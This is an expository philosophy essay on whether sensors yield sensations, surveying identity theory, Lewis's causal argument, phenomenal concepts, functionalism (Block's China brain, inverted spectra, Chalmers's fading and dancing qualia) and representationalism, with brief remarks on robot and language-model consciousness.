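Smart's reply to Black works only if people can notice that two experiences are alike without being able to say how, and he wasn't sure that they could. People often see a family resemblance between two faces without being able to say what it consists of. But someone who compares the after-image with the sight of an orange seems able to say how they are alike, since both have the same orange look, which is the quality Black's objection was about.

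Place presented the identity as a scientific hypothesis, which Smart thought was only partly right. Observation can show that experiences depend on the brain rather than the heart. But no experiment could decide between the identity theory and epiphenomenalism, the view that brain processes cause sensations and the sensations cause nothing physical.

Smart compared epiphenomenalism with the theory of Philip Gosse, a nineteenth-century naturalist who believed that God created the earth about six thousand years ago with the fossils already in the rocks. No evidence could refute Gosse's theory, but it leaves millions of facts about fossils unexplained. Smart says that his appeal to simplicity depends on there being no compelling philosophical argument for dualism, and anyone who accepts Kripke's argument or the zombie argument thinks there is one.

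### Lewis's causal argument

David Lewis wanted a stronger reason than simplicity. Lewis (1966), in *An Argument for the Identity Theory*, begins with a combination lock for a bicycle chain. Being unlocked is the state that setting the combination causes, and that lets the lock open when someone pulls it gently. Inside the lock is a row of slotted discs. Setting the combination lines up the slots, which lets the lock open. So for locks of this type, being unlocked and having the slots in line are the same state, not two states that happen to go together.

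His argument about experience has the same form:

1. What makes an experience the experience it is, by definition, is its causal role, meaning its typical causes and effects.
2. The typical effects of experiences include physical events, such as a hand pulling away from a stove.
3. Physical events have only physical explanations, so nothing non-physical causes them.
4. So whatever plays the causal role of an experience is physical.
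5. The only physical states that could plausibly play such roles are states of the nervous system.
6. So experiences are states of the nervous system.

The third step allows non-physical things to exist, as long as they have no physical effects. Lewis argues that such things could not be experiences, because experiences by definition have physical effects. An epiphenomenalist might reply that a non-physical feeling always accompanies its brain state, so it could equally be called a cause. Lewis compares the feeling to a machine's "power on" light, which may come on every time the motor runs, even though the current drives the motor.

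Lewis doesn't try to prove the first step, which is the one his opponents dispute. Levine, for example, thinks the ordinary notion of pain also includes how it feels. Lewis answered objections of this kind in *Mad Pain and Martian Pain*, which he reprinted in 1983 with a postscript. He says that pain is a feeling, and that for a state to be pain is the same as for it to feel painful, so a theory of what makes a state pain is also a theory of how it feels. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks he forgot about feelings, but it won't persuade Levine, who doubts that the causal role settles how pain feels.

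Farkas's *Closing (or at Least Narrowing) the Explanatory Gap* (2022) gives Lewis's side some support. Farkas points out that Levine looks for a fit between the feel of pain and C-fibres, and suggests looking instead for one between the feel and the causal role. Pain feels unpleasant, which explains why people try to avoid it. It would be much stranger if a pleasant tickle had the same effect. This partly explains why the state that plays pain's role has that feel rather than another.

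Farkas doesn't think her proposal closes the explanatory gap completely. One can still ask why the state feels like anything at all, or why a shade of red doesn't look slightly darker. The proposal also doesn't favour physicalism. She suggests that an experience has its causal role because of how it feels, whereas Lewis defines the experience by its role.

### Why an identity might not need explaining

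Many physicalists, prominently David Papineau, now respond to Levine by questioning his demand for an explanation. If pain is a brain state, there aren't two things whose connection needs explaining. An astronomer can explain why people once took the Morning Star and the Evening Star for two bodies, but can't explain why Venus is Venus. Block (2002), in *The Harder Problem of Consciousness*, agrees that no one can explain a true identity. He uses a slightly more realistic example than C-fibres, suggesting that a certain visual experience might be an oscillation between the cortex and the thalamus, a structure deep in the brain.

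Block doesn't think this is enough, because the claim remains puzzling in a way that "water is H2O" does not. People can't see how one property could be both the look of orange and an oscillation. Block thinks physicalists can ease the puzzlement by explaining how two such different concepts could refer to the same property. To explain this, they need an account of phenomenal concepts, which people gain by having an experience and attending to it.

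Brian Loar gave the best-known account in 1990. Chalmers (2006) explains it in *Phenomenal Concepts and the Explanatory Gap* with the example of a cactus. A hiker who has seen a certain kind of cactus several times may recognise "one of those" without knowing any botany, while a botanist thinks of the same kind through its scientific classification. The hiker recognises the cactus by a further property, such as the visual experience it causes. But people don't recognise a feeling through a further feeling that it causes. Loar proposes that the feeling itself presents it to the person's mind.

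Papineau compares phenomenal concepts to quotation marks. A sentence about the word "stove" can contain the word itself. Similarly, he suggests, a thought about the feeling of warmth contains the feeling, or a copy of it in imagination, with something like "that state" attached. A neuroscientist can think of the same state as a pattern of firing without feeling warm, so the scientific thought can seem to leave the warmth out, even if both thoughts are about the same brain state.

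This would also explain why nobody can deduce what warmth feels like from neuroscience. Lewis's postscript describes a device that could illustrate the point, although he used it to defend his view that knowing what an experience is like is an ability. The device stores and reasons with whatever information people give it. It can recognise a pattern only after making a template from an example, so it could have a full description of a pattern and still be unable to recognise it. This limitation comes from how the device works and is not mysterious. Physicalists who appeal to phenomenal concepts think that people have a roughly similar limitation, and that it makes one physical state seem like two things.

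### Chalmers's dilemma

Chalmers argues that no account of phenomenal concepts can do what these physicalists want. The account has to explain people's epistemic situation, including the fact that Mary learns something when she first sees red. Physics also has to be able to explain why people have such concepts. Otherwise the physicalist has only replaced a gap between the brain and feelings with a gap between the brain and concepts of feelings. Chalmers's argument relies on zombies, which the physicalists he has in mind accept as conceivable but not possible. He asks whether we can conceive of a zombie that lacks the special features of our phenomenal concepts.

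If we can, which is the first horn of the dilemma, then a complete physical description of a person doesn't explain why the person has concepts with those features, just as it doesn't explain why the person has experiences.

The second horn is that we can't. Then a zombie has the special features too. But Chalmers says that when Zombie Mary leaves her black and white room, she gains much less than Mary does. She becomes able to sort red things from green ones and to think "I am in this state now", but she doesn't learn what seeing red is like, because for her it isn't like anything. If Mary and Zombie Mary have the same concepts and only Mary gains this knowledge, the concepts don't explain it.

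Chalmers tests Papineau's account by imagining an engineer who builds a system that can embed its own internal state, N, in a thought of the form "that state: N". The engineer then replaces N with another state, M, that does the same job. Nothing suggests that the system would notice, and it could still think "I am in that state", but it would know nothing about what distinguishes M from N. If the engineer could start with a felt state, the concept might give the system real knowledge of it, but then physicalists would be assuming the feeling they hoped to make less puzzling. Lewis's device has the same problem, since we can understand its templates completely without supposing that it knows what anything is like.

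The physicalist philosopher Katalin Balog denies that zombies know less than we do. She suggests that when a zombie says it is conscious, its word "conscious" refers to one of its brain states, so what it says is true. Chalmers replies by imagining two zombies who disagree about whether they are conscious in a sense that goes beyond anything they do. The zombie who says they aren't seems to be right, though the corresponding claim would be wrong in our world. Chalmers allows that we might conceive of beings with some substitute for consciousness that they know as well as we know our experiences, but he needs only zombies without any such substitute to be conceivable.

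Other physicalists say that Mary gains less than she seems to. They compare her new knowledge to knowing what time it is now, which she couldn't learn even from a complete timetable of the universe. Chalmers answers that someone who knew all the objective facts, including what time it was for Mary, would have nothing left to learn about her "now". That person might still not know what Mary's experience of the rose is like, which is evidence that the comparison fails.

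A more promising reply is that the standard of explanation is too strict. Block and Robert Stalnaker argued that even the explanation of water by H2O doesn't let anyone deduce the facts about water from microphysics by reasoning alone. If they are right, physicalists needn't offer such a deduction for phenomenal concepts. Chalmers disagrees about water, but he also points out that the reply would remove the original explanatory gap too. Physicalists could accept that result, since they would no longer need phenomenal concepts to explain the gap.

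Chalmers thinks the most reasonable reply is to accept the first horn. A physicalist who already accepts without further explanation that feelings are brain states can accept the same about phenomenal concepts. Chalmers claims only that phenomenal concepts give no reason to believe physicalism, not that his dilemma refutes it. Lewis's causal argument would provide a reason if its first step is true.

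### The madman, the Martian and Commander Data

Even if sensations are physical states, identity theorists still have to specify which ones. In *Mad Pain and Martian Pain*, Lewis imagined a madman and a Martian. When the madman is in the brain state that other people are in when they are in pain, he snaps his fingers, thinks about mathematics and has no wish to make it stop. The Martian, the model for Levine's hydraulic aliens, reacts to injury as people do but lacks that brain state. Lewis wanted to say that both are in pain, but identifying pain with a human brain state leaves out the Martian, and identifying it with a causal role leaves out the madman.

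Lewis's solution is that someone is in pain if they are in the state that plays the role of pain in the appropriate population. The madman is in the state that plays that role in humans, and the Martian is in the state that plays it in Martians. Likewise, being unlocked consists of having the slots lined up in one design of lock, but of a different state in an electronic lock. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *David Lewis* describes his theory as reconciling the motives for the identity theory with those for functionalism. Lewis called it an identity theory.

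Lewis then had to say which population is appropriate. Eric Schwitzgebel's *David Lewis, Anesthesia by Genocide* (2011) lists his four criteria: that the population be us, because "pain" is our word; that the creature belong to it; that the creature not be exceptional in it; and that it be a natural kind, such as a species. The criteria conflict over a mad Martian, who has the hydraulic state that plays the role of pain in other Martians but not in him. Human beings, Martians and mad Martians are all candidates for his population, and each group meets two of the four criteria.

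The solution also has the consequence in Schwitzgebel's title, which is hard to believe. If everyone except the madmen died, the madman's state might no longer count as pain, so other people's deaths could relieve his headache without changing anything inside his head.

Block's version of the problem concerns Commander Data, the android from *Star Trek*. Pautz and Stoljar quote his definition of Data as "a merely superficial functional isomorph of us" in *Themes in Ned Block's Philosophy of Mind and Consciousness*. Data's states have the same causal relations to each other, to stimuli and to behaviour that common sense attributes to ours. But his brain is made of silicon chips, and it may work quite differently from ours below the level that common sense describes.

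Suppose neuroscientists establish that a visual experience is an oscillation between the cortex and the thalamus. In humans, this oscillation always occurs in nerve tissue and always plays the same role in their mental lives. People can't tell from their concepts of their own experiences whether the tissue or the role matters, so they have no basis for deciding whether the android Data is conscious.

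Levine's aliens raised a similar difficulty, but Block focuses on a conflict between two beliefs that many scientists and philosophers share. One is that consciousness is real and can't be defined by what it does. The other is that scientists should expect to find its physical nature. Block holds both, and he isn't a general sceptic about other minds, since he says that bats are undoubtedly conscious and laptops are not. Someone who defines consciousness by its causal role avoids the conflict and can say at once that Data is conscious. Block notes that such a person may take the difficulty as a reason to reject Block's view of consciousness.

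### Warmth in nerves and in circuits

The identity theory allows that a machine could have a state that does everything warmth does in human beings, and still not feel warmth. The artificial hand at the stove would be such a machine if only nerve cells could be in the state that is warmth. On Lewis's version, the hand might feel warmth, because the appropriate population might consist of such machines, and in them a state of the circuits would play the role of warmth.

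John Searle, the best-known defender of the biological view, held that brains cause consciousness through their biological powers, and that simulating a brain on a computer no more produces consciousness than simulating a stomach digests food. In a 2025 article in *Behavioral and Brain Sciences*, Anil Seth defends a related view. He ties consciousness to being a living organism and doubts that computation is enough. Block returned to the subject the same year in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences*, taking seriously the possibility that consciousness depends on both the brain's computations and the biological mechanisms that carry them out.

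These views leave open whether consciousness needs biological material or only a certain kind of physical process. Fire, by analogy, needs combustion but not wood. Gas also burns, but a computer simulation of a forest fire burns nothing. If the sensation of warmth requires carbon-based cells, no silicon device could have it. If it requires a process that living cells happen to carry out, such as regulating their own chemistry, an ordinary computer might lack the sensation while an artificial device that carried out the process had it. Block's oscillation could be read either way, since circuits can oscillate too.

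Searle's comparison with digestion supports only the claim about process. A chemist could digest food in a glass vessel with the right acids and enzymes. To show that artificial sensors could never supply warmth, a defender of the biological view would have to identify something living tissue does that no artificial device could do. *Does consciousness require biology?* (2025), a blog post about Block's argument, asks readers to name such a mechanism and expresses doubt that one exists.

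## Functionalism: the right causal role is enough

In *What is Functionalism?*, Block (1996) introduces functionalism as a subject that includes the question "What makes a pain a pain?" Functionalists answer that a state is a pain because of what typically causes it, how it affects the creature's other mental states, and what it leads the creature to do. Anything with this causal role is a pain, whatever it consists of, so they think it is a mistake to search living tissue for a special ingredient.

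Lewis also defined pain by its causal role, but he identified it with the physical state that plays the role. In his example of a bicycle lock, being unlocked is having the slots lined up. Many functionalists would say instead that being unlocked is having *something or other* inside that lets the lock open. On this view, a bicycle lock and an electronic lock can be in the same state, even though one contains discs and the other a circuit.

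### Defining pain without mental words

A definition of pain by its role seems to go in a circle. Pain makes people wish for relief, but a wish is another mental state, and any account of that wish will probably mention pain. Lewis avoided the circle with a technique he adapted from the mathematician and philosopher Frank Ramsey. It works on any theory of pain, including this one, which is much too short to be true:

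> Damage to the skin causes pain. Pain causes a wish for relief, and together they cause the person to pull away and cry out.

Now put *x* for "pain" and *y* for "a wish for relief", and claim only that there are two such states:

> There are states *x* and *y* such that damage to the skin causes *x*, *x* causes *y*, and *x* and *y* together cause the person to pull away and cry out.

The mental words have gone. A person is in pain if there are two states related in this way and the person is in *x*. A person wishes for relief if there are two such states and the person is in *y*. Neither definition uses the other word, so there is no circle. A serious theory would cover many mental states and need a variable for each. If T(*x*₁, …, *x*ₙ) is the whole theory with variables in place of its mental words, and *x*₁ replaces "pain", then:

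> S is in pain if and only if ∃*x*₁ … ∃*x*ₙ [T(*x*₁, …, *x*ₙ) and S is in *x*₁].

The symbol ∃ means "there is". Block points out in *Troubles with Functionalism* that Lewis's method removes the mental terms but keeps the terms for inputs and outputs, such as "skin" and "pull away", which connect the definition to the physical world.

An amateur engineer could easily build a device that satisfies the short definition, using a rubber sheet that detects cuts, two relays, a motor and a recorded cry. Hardly anyone would think the device was in pain. Functionalists reply that real pain does far more. It interrupts thought, competes with hunger and fear, leaves memories, and makes a person careful near stoves for years after a burn. The device has no states that do all this.

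For the same reason, a sensor alone never has a sensation on this view. Heat changes a thermometer, as it changes a person, but the thermometer has no chill to relieve, no wish to stay by the fire and no belief that the fire is lit. A thermostat differs only in that it also controls a boiler. In a person, the state that heat causes is connected to wishes, beliefs and memories, and those connections make it a sensation of warmth.

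Suppose surgeons replace the nerve endings in someone's hand with electronic heat sensors that send the same signals up the arm. A functionalist will say that the person feels warmth as before, since everything beyond the skin still plays its old role. On this view, the warmth is an internal state that either nerve endings or electronic sensors can cause. So sensing guarantees a sensation if "sensing" includes the whole causal organisation, but not if it means only what happens at the skin.

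### Octopuses and machine tables

Hilary Putnam, who did the most to make functionalism popular in the 1960s, compared mental states to the states of a Turing machine, an abstract model of a computer. A machine table describes such a machine completely by listing what it does next for each state and input. A lamp with a push button has a table of two lines. In state A, a press turns the lamp on and puts the machine in state B. In state B, a press turns the lamp off and returns the machine to state A. State A is defined entirely by its role in this table, so a relay, a set of gears or a person could be in it.

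Putnam used this idea against the identity theory, the view that every mental state is a type of brain state. If pain is a type of brain state, people, reptiles and octopuses must all be in the same physical state when they hurt, and nothing can be in that state without being in pain. Any possible extraterrestrial that feels pain must be able to be in it too. The same must hold for every other mental state, so the theory would be false if hunger alone were physically different in an octopus and a person. Putnam thought these creatures were far more likely to share an organisation than a chemistry.

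Block (1978), in *The China Brain*, an abridgement of *Troubles with Functionalism*, says the argument gets its force from the difficulty of thinking of an interesting physical property that all possible versions of a machine state share and nothing else has. Pointing out that the same machine can be made of wood or metal isn't enough, because wooden and metal things share many physical properties. Functionalists therefore accuse identity theorists of chauvinism, of denying minds to creatures merely because their insides are unlike ours. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on functionalism adds that some philosophers now think the identity theory can include more creatures than functionalists assumed.

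Putnam also needs the octopus and the person to be in the *same* type of mental state. An identity theorist can answer that octopus pain and human pain are two different physical states that share a name because they have similar effects. We could still ask whether they feel alike, but Levine thought nobody could answer that question about his aliens with D-valves. Putnam's argument is decisive for someone who already thinks that states with the same causal role feel the same, but it gives other people less reason to change their minds.

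### A billion people with radios

Block thinks functionalists attribute minds to things that lack them, a mistake he calls liberalism, the opposite of chauvinism. He imagines a body that looks human from outside. Nerves from its sense organs light up lamps inside a hollow head, and buttons in the head work its muscles. A crowd of little men runs the body by following a machine table that describes some real person. A card on the wall shows the current state. One man's entire job is to wait until the card reads G and lamp 17 comes on, then press button 191 and change the card to M. He doesn't need to understand what the body is doing.

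To bring the case closer to something physically possible, Block replaces the little men with the billion people who then lived in China. Each has a two-way radio, and satellites display the letter for the current state. For one hour they give the body the same functional organisation as the person. If someone burns the body's hand during that hour, the body pulls away and cries out, and a functionalist of the kind Block has in mind must say that it is in pain. Block doubts that the system feels anything.

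It would certainly react slowly, but Block doesn't think that matters. He points out that people might meet intelligent beings so slow that they looked motionless except in time-lapse films. Those beings would have to slow down films of humans to make sense of them.

Block takes more seriously the objection that a brain seems no more likely to have feelings than a crowd of people does. He replies that people know they have both brains and qualia, so they know that brains can have qualia, however odd that seems. Nobody knows this about the crowd, and its behaviour isn't evidence for it, because there is a better explanation of why the body winces, which is that its designers made it imitate someone who winces. Block concludes that functionalists need to give a reason to accept such a strange consequence. He allows that his argument would fail if someone could explain the strangeness away.

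According to Tye's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, William Lycan thinks our size misleads us when we judge that the crowd feels no pain. A creature as small as a neuron, trapped inside a human head, might be just as sure that nothing around it was conscious. Like the visitor to Leibniz's mill, it would see the parts but not the whole. This gives us reason to distrust our intuition about the crowd, without giving us any reason to think the crowd does feel pain.

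Lycan also proposed narrowing functionalism to exclude such cases. A state would have to play its role because evolution gave it that purpose, and the role would include details of human physiology. Block, in his article *Qualia*, objects that the physiological details would rule out other animals that have minds. A functionalist who makes this change gives up multiple realisation, which was the main reason for being a functionalist.

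According to Sayan's *A Closer Look at the Chinese Nation Argument* (1987), Paul and Patricia Churchland argued that an adequate table for a mind would need at least 10^30,000,000 little men. Nobody can picture such a crowd, so intuitions about it shouldn't count for much. But the number is so large because each man handles only one line of the table. If each person did the work of a neuron instead, as in Tye's version of the story, a hundred billion people would be enough. That is a hundred times the population Block imagined, and no harder to picture than a billion.

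### What a duplicate would believe

In 1975 Sydney Shoemaker argued that a full functional duplicate of a person could not lack qualia altogether. The duplicate would share all the person's beliefs, including beliefs about its own states, so the system operated by the Chinese population would believe it was in pain when its hand burned. Shoemaker held that anything with such beliefs must have some experiences.

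Many opponents of functionalism about qualia can grant that the duplicate has the beliefs but deny that it therefore has the experiences. Place could grant the beliefs, since he thought behaviour and tendencies to behave were enough for believing. If believing is only a matter of causal role, they can say, the zombie version of Tye on the beach believes that it is enjoying the wine but enjoys nothing. Shoemaker needs some reason why a belief about one's own experience cannot be so completely wrong.

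Even if he has one, the argument shows only that the right organisation guarantees *some* feeling when the hand burns. It leaves open whether the system feels what a person would. Shoemaker accepted this because he thought two people with the same organisation could differ in their colour experiences.

### Violets and marigolds

Locke argued that if a violet looked to one person the way a marigold looked to another, neither person's ideas would be false, since both could tell the flowers apart and use the colour words correctly. He thought objects probably look much the same to everyone. In 1972 Block and Jerry Fodor used this kind of case, known as the inverted spectrum, against functionalism. If two people could have the same functional organisation while one saw ripe tomatoes the way the other saw grass, that organisation would not determine what colours look like.

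We can easily imagine two people who agree about which things are red but whose colour experiences are swapped. It is harder to be sure that they have the same functional organisation. Tye compares them to two computers that both give the product of any two numbers, where one might add repeatedly and the other look up the answer in a table. People who say and do all the same things about colour might likewise differ in their finer functional organisation, and a functionalist can say that this is why their experiences differ.

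Opponents of functionalism can still imagine two people who match functionally at every level but see colours differently. Tye thinks that physicalists, at least, can't rely on this. They can just as easily imagine two people who are alike molecule for molecule but see colours differently, and they have to call that impossible, so it is unclear why they should trust imagination about functional duplicates. Block replies that any physicalist should accept that experiences depend on physical constitution, which rules out such differences between physical duplicates but not between functional ones. Tye says he has yet to see a convincing argument that the two cases differ. Dualists avoid this problem, but they have to explain how non-physical qualities could affect what anyone does.

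Block also tries to describe inversion in terms of the brain. Suppose ripe tomatoes produce X-oscillations in a visual area of Ann's brain and Y-oscillations in Ben's, while grass does the reverse. A defender of inversion might conclude that tomatoes look to Ann as grass looks to Ben. A functionalist can reply that Ann's X-oscillations lead her to say "red" and to group tomatoes with blood, that Ben's Y-oscillations do the same for him, and that these larger patterns of oscillations and effects are two physical versions of a single experience. Block admits that the defender of inversion is stuck at this stage. Someone who believes in the explanatory gap has no grounds to insist that the local oscillation determines the experience.

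He therefore moves the inversion into one person's life:

1. Ann has normal colour vision.
2. Surgeons put colour-inverting devices in her eyes, and tomatoes now look to her the way grass used to look.
3. She adapts and calls tomatoes "red" without thinking, but remembers that they once looked different.
4. She loses those memories.

Ann works the same way at the end as at the beginning in the relevant respects, yet tomatoes seem to look different to her. This version has the advantage that she can report the change soon after it happens. Functionalists have attacked the second, third and fourth stages. Block thinks the third is the most vulnerable, because Ann's responses have to change so much as she adapts that tomatoes might go back to looking the way they did before.

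Colour experiences may also be arranged too unevenly to be exchanged without anyone noticing. If red is by nature a warm colour and green a cool one, someone whose experiences of the two were exchanged should respond to them differently from other people. Block answers that warmth and coolness could be exchanged too, and that the evidence for fixed effects, such as blue calming people, was poor when he wrote. Measurements of which colours look alike help show whether any exchange would go unnoticed by humans. But Shoemaker pointed out that a closely related species might have evenly arranged colour experiences, and functionalism would lose much of its appeal if it were true of our colour experiences but false of theirs.

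Someone who accepts Shoemaker's argument and also thinks inversion is possible will hold the mixed view that Levine criticised. On this view, a creature has qualia because of the causal role, but which qualia it has depends on its physical make-up. Something with an artificial hand would therefore feel a burn if the hand's controller had the full organisation of a human nervous system, but the feeling might be unlike any a human has had.

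### Replacing neurons one at a time

Chalmers thinks that the appeals to intuition lead to a standoff, and that a different kind of thought experiment can break it. In *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, Chalmers (1995) defends the principle of organisational invariance, according to which, if a system is conscious, anything with the same fine-grained functional organisation has exactly similar experiences. A system's functional organisation consists of how many parts it has, what states each part can be in, and how each part's next state depends on the other parts and on the inputs. A description of this organisation has to be detailed enough to determine everything the system is disposed to do, and Chalmers mostly assumes that a description at the level of neurons is enough.

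Since he also defends the zombie argument, he claims only that the actual laws of nature rule out a duplicate without qualia.

Suppose a silicon duplicate of Chalmers, called Robot, could have his organisation and feel nothing. Chalmers is at a basketball game, surrounded by noise and bright red and yellow uniforms, with a throbbing headache. We replace one of his neurons with a chip that takes in the same electrical and chemical signals and sends out the same responses. Then we replace the neuron next to it, and go on until no neurons remain. The organisation never changes, so he behaves the same way at every stage. Yet he starts with vivid experiences and ends, as Robot, with none.

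His experience might vanish all at once. Replacing a single neuron would then end his whole experience of the basketball game, and a surgeon could make that experience disappear and return by swapping the neuron and its replacement back and forth. Chalmers finds this very hard to believe, because the basic laws of nature contain no other jumps of this kind.

If experience fades instead, then somewhere in the middle is a person, Joe, who sees pale pink where Chalmers sees bright red, hears a distant rumble where Chalmers hears a roar, and feels only a slight twinge where Chalmers has a headache. Because Joe has the same organisation as Chalmers, he still exclaims over the bright uniforms, complains of the noise and the headache, and sincerely judges that he has all these vivid experiences. Joe is therefore conscious and reasons as well as anyone, but is wrong about nearly everything he feels.

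Chalmers's argument depends on the premise that a conscious being who is rational, attentive and free of malfunction is not so badly and systematically wrong about its own experience. If this is true, experience neither vanishes suddenly nor fades, and Robot sees the game as vividly as Chalmers does.

The same reasoning applies if tiny people with radios replace the neurons, so Chalmers accepts that Block's crowd would have experiences if it copied the brain's organisation closely enough.

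### Red and blue

The fading qualia thought experiment does not refute the mixed view. If Robot sees blue where Chalmers sees red, the people in between can see intermediate colours that are just as vivid and varied, and none of them has to be badly mistaken about their experiences. So Chalmers adds a second thought experiment, dancing qualia.

If the replacement happens in ten equal steps, at least one step must change the colour noticeably, because red and blue are so different. The systems just before and after that step differ in no more than a tenth of their parts. For simplicity, we can suppose that one sees red and the other blue, and that Chalmers is the one who sees red. Surgeons copy the silicon circuit that makes the other system different, install the copy in his head as a backup, and add a switch that puts either the circuit or his own neurons in control.

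When they flip the switch, he becomes almost exactly like the system that sees blue, so the apple on his desk should look blue instead of red. If they flip it repeatedly, the colour should switch back and forth. But his functional organisation stays the same, so he won't flinch, exclaim or think that something has changed. Chalmers finds it even harder to believe that someone could stare at an apple and not notice its colour change from red to blue.

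He concedes that the argument allows a very slight inversion, made up of steps too small to notice, and changes at the edge of the visual field, where nobody is attending. It also doesn't cover duplicates that run much faster or slower than a brain. He thinks a law of nature could allow any of these exceptions, but that such a law would be arbitrary.

### Could Joe be so wrong?

People have been badly wrong about their own experience. Blind patients with Anton syndrome, for example, insist that they can see. Chalmers answers that such patients are no longer fully rational, whereas Joe thinks as clearly as anyone. According to Mogensen (2025), in *How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, Block doubts this distinction because Joe malfunctions too, since his introspection gives him the wrong answer every time. Chalmers infers that nothing is wrong with Joe from his having the same organisation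 as a healthy person. Block objects that this assumes organisation is all that matters, which is the point in dispute. Mogensen thinks the objection is fair but expects that someone could repair the argument, because Joe's case remains bizarre.

Searle denied that Joe would have to be wrong. He imagined that a patient might realise with horror, as the chips went in, that he was going blind, try to say so, and hear his own voice calmly describing a red object. Chalmers replies that nothing in the patient's head could account for the horror, because the remaining neurons are doing what they always did and Searle would hardly attribute the new thoughts to the chips. This is a strong reply to anyone who believes that a change in thought requires some change in how the brain works.

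Schwitzgebel (2010), in *Chalmers's Fading/Dancing Qualia and Self-Knowledge*, disputes the premise as it applies to the dancing colours. He doesn't find it absurd that introspection would miss a real change in experience if the new circuit sends exactly the same signals to the front of the brain as the old one did. A person can notice a change only if it affects the processes used for introspection. Chalmers at first thought dancing qualia the stronger of his two arguments, but Mogensen reports that Chalmers has since changed his mind.

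The difficulty comes from the evidence for the premise. Chalmers generalises from familiar cases, all of which are creatures whose brains contain only living cells. Anyone who thinks that Robot feels nothing already believes that an organisation like ours can produce sincere but entirely false reports of vivid red. Joe has the same organisation, so the sceptic may ask why his faint experience should make his reports more reliable. Chalmers thinks that there is nobody inside Robot to be mistaken, while Joe is conscious and mistaken. That difference makes Joe's mistake more disturbing, but it doesn't show that the mistake is impossible.

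Performing the operation would not help either. Chalmers says that he could have the switch installed and would report a constant red throughout, and that this evidence would be hard to dispute. But he would give the same report whether or not the colour had changed.

He can also point out that the molecules in a living brain change constantly while its neurons go on doing the same jobs. If qualia depended on the material as well as the organisation, the colours a person experiences might be changing right now, and the person could not rule this out by saying they would have noticed. A defender of the biological view can answer that only some features of living cells matter and that these stay the same, but then has to say which ones.

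Mogensen's own objection doesn't dispute the premise. He supposes that a vivid experience is a pattern of activity across the whole brain, and that it has to be brain activity. As the chips go in, the pattern stays the same, but it gradually becomes unclear whether it still counts as brain activity. He compares this to replacing the bronze in a statue of Aristotle with gold, bit by bit. Halfway through, it is unclear whether the statue is still a bronze of Aristotle, but it is certainly not a bronze of anyone else. Similarly, it may be unclear whether Joe still has the original vivid experience, but clear that he doesn't have a duller one. If so, nobody in the series is definitely conscious and badly wrong about their experience.

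This has two drawbacks. It requires borderline cases of consciousness, which Chalmers and Tye, among others, find hard to accept, though Mogensen points out that consciousness presumably evolved by small steps. It also requires that no part of the pattern be conscious on its own. Otherwise surgeons could start by replacing all the neurons that handle vision, leaving someone who definitely heard the crowd and saw nothing, but insisted that he could see.

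If Chalmers is right, an artificial duplicate of a person would feel what the person feels. That doesn't mean anyone could build one, since, as Mogensen notes, the principle could hold even if no silicon part could do everything a neuron does. The principle also doesn't imply that feelings are identical to functional states. Chalmers calls his position nonreductive functionalism because the link between organisation and experience may be only a law of nature. In that case, Levine's question of why this organisation should feel like warmth would have no answer beyond the law.

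We can also conclude little from the principle about Commander Data, who shares with humans only the organisation that common sense describes. If the parts of his brain don't correspond to the parts of a human one, a series of small replacements can't turn a human brain into his.

### Crediting a robot with pain

People will probably have to decide whether machines that are not close copies of anyone are conscious. Tye thinks they should judge robots much as they judge animals. He would first look for a little intelligence, since conscious animals have at least that. Then he would check whether the robot behaves like a person who is hurt, down to the facial expressions, and has inner states that interact as a person's do. These features made his imagined robot a good candidate for pain.

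Passing Tye's test takes more than the right behaviour. The rubber sheet with its recorded cry would fail, and so would a skilfully operated puppet. Block's crowd might pass, because its states interact as a person's do, but Block would still say that it winces because someone designed it to. Tye offers the test as a guide to where the evidence points, and it will persuade people only to the extent that they already think similar organisation is evidence of similar feeling.

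Some people think certain large language models are already conscious, partly because the models talk about enduring pain for a reward. Tye replies that talking about such a trade-off is very different from making one. The hungry person with the hot plate holds on because the desire for food outweighs the pain, but would let go if the plate were hotter or the hunger weaker. A system can produce a sentence about the plate without having any state that heat causes, that hunger counteracts, or that would make it let go.

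## Sensations as information about the world

Functionalists define the sensation of warmth by its causes and effects. Representationalists add that a sensation carries information and that how it feels depends on what it represents. On their view, to feel warmth is, roughly, to register in a particular way that something is warm. Thermometers also register temperature, so representationalists see a smaller gap between sensors and sensations than Leibniz or Levine did, though they don't think a thermometer feels anything.

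### Eloise and the tree

One reason for the view is an observation that people can check for themselves. Harman (1990), in *The intrinsic quality of experience*, imagines a woman called Eloise looking at a tree. She sees green and brown as colours of the tree. Harman predicts that anyone who looks at a tree and tries to attend to the experience instead will find only more features of the tree, such as where it stands relative to the viewer. By contrast, someone looking at a painting of a unicorn can attend to the patches of paint that depict it. Harman denies that Eloise can be aware of any corresponding "mental paint" that represents the tree in her experience.

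Philosophers call this the transparency of experience, because attention seems to pass through the experience to its object. Hallucinations seem transparent too. Suppose someone sees a ripe tomato and hallucinates an identical one to its right. The two look alike, so if the red on the left is the color of a tomato, the red on the right is too, even though the second tomato doesn't exist.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Representational Theories of Consciousness* (2000) treats after-images in the same way. Someone with a green after-image has an experience that represents a green blob at some spot in the room where there is none. Place also denied that there was a green object, but he said only that the experience is like the one people have when they see green light. Smart found it difficult to say how the two experiences are alike, but representationalists can say that both represent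 something as green.

Few philosophers deny that experiences represent things, and transparency makes this plausible. Representationalists need the stronger claim that people can find nothing else in their experience, and critics have looked for exceptions. When a short-sighted woman takes off her glasses, she notices the blur, but the street sign doesn't look as if someone had smudged its letters. Tye answers that her experience gives her less information about where the edges of the letters are, whereas a smudged sign would look as if it had fuzzy edges in definite places. In Christopher Peacocke's example, two trees of the same height stand at different distances. They look equally tall, yet the nearer one takes up more of the view. Tye answers that the experience also represents the angle each tree covers from the viewer's position.

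Block has a more basic objection. People know by introspection what it is like to see blue. If this quality is in fact an intrinsic feature of the experience, then they are aware of an intrinsic feature, even if it doesn't seem like one to them. The objection seems right, because attending to the blue of a vase may not reveal what kind of thing the blue is. Transparency therefore supports representationalism but doesn't establish it.

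### A fuel gauge

A person can represent red by saying "red" or writing "rouge", but neither makes anything look red. Representationalists therefore have to say which representations are experiences.

Fred Dretske's answer in *Naturalizing the Mind* (1995) starts from a definition of representation. According to Skokowski's *Review of Naturalizing the Mind*, Dretske holds that something represents a property if and only if it has the function of indicating that property. The needle of a fuel gauge, for example, indicates the level of petrol in the tank because it moves with that level. Its position also depends on whether the wiring is sound, but its function is to indicate fuel, so it represents the fuel level and not the state of the wiring.

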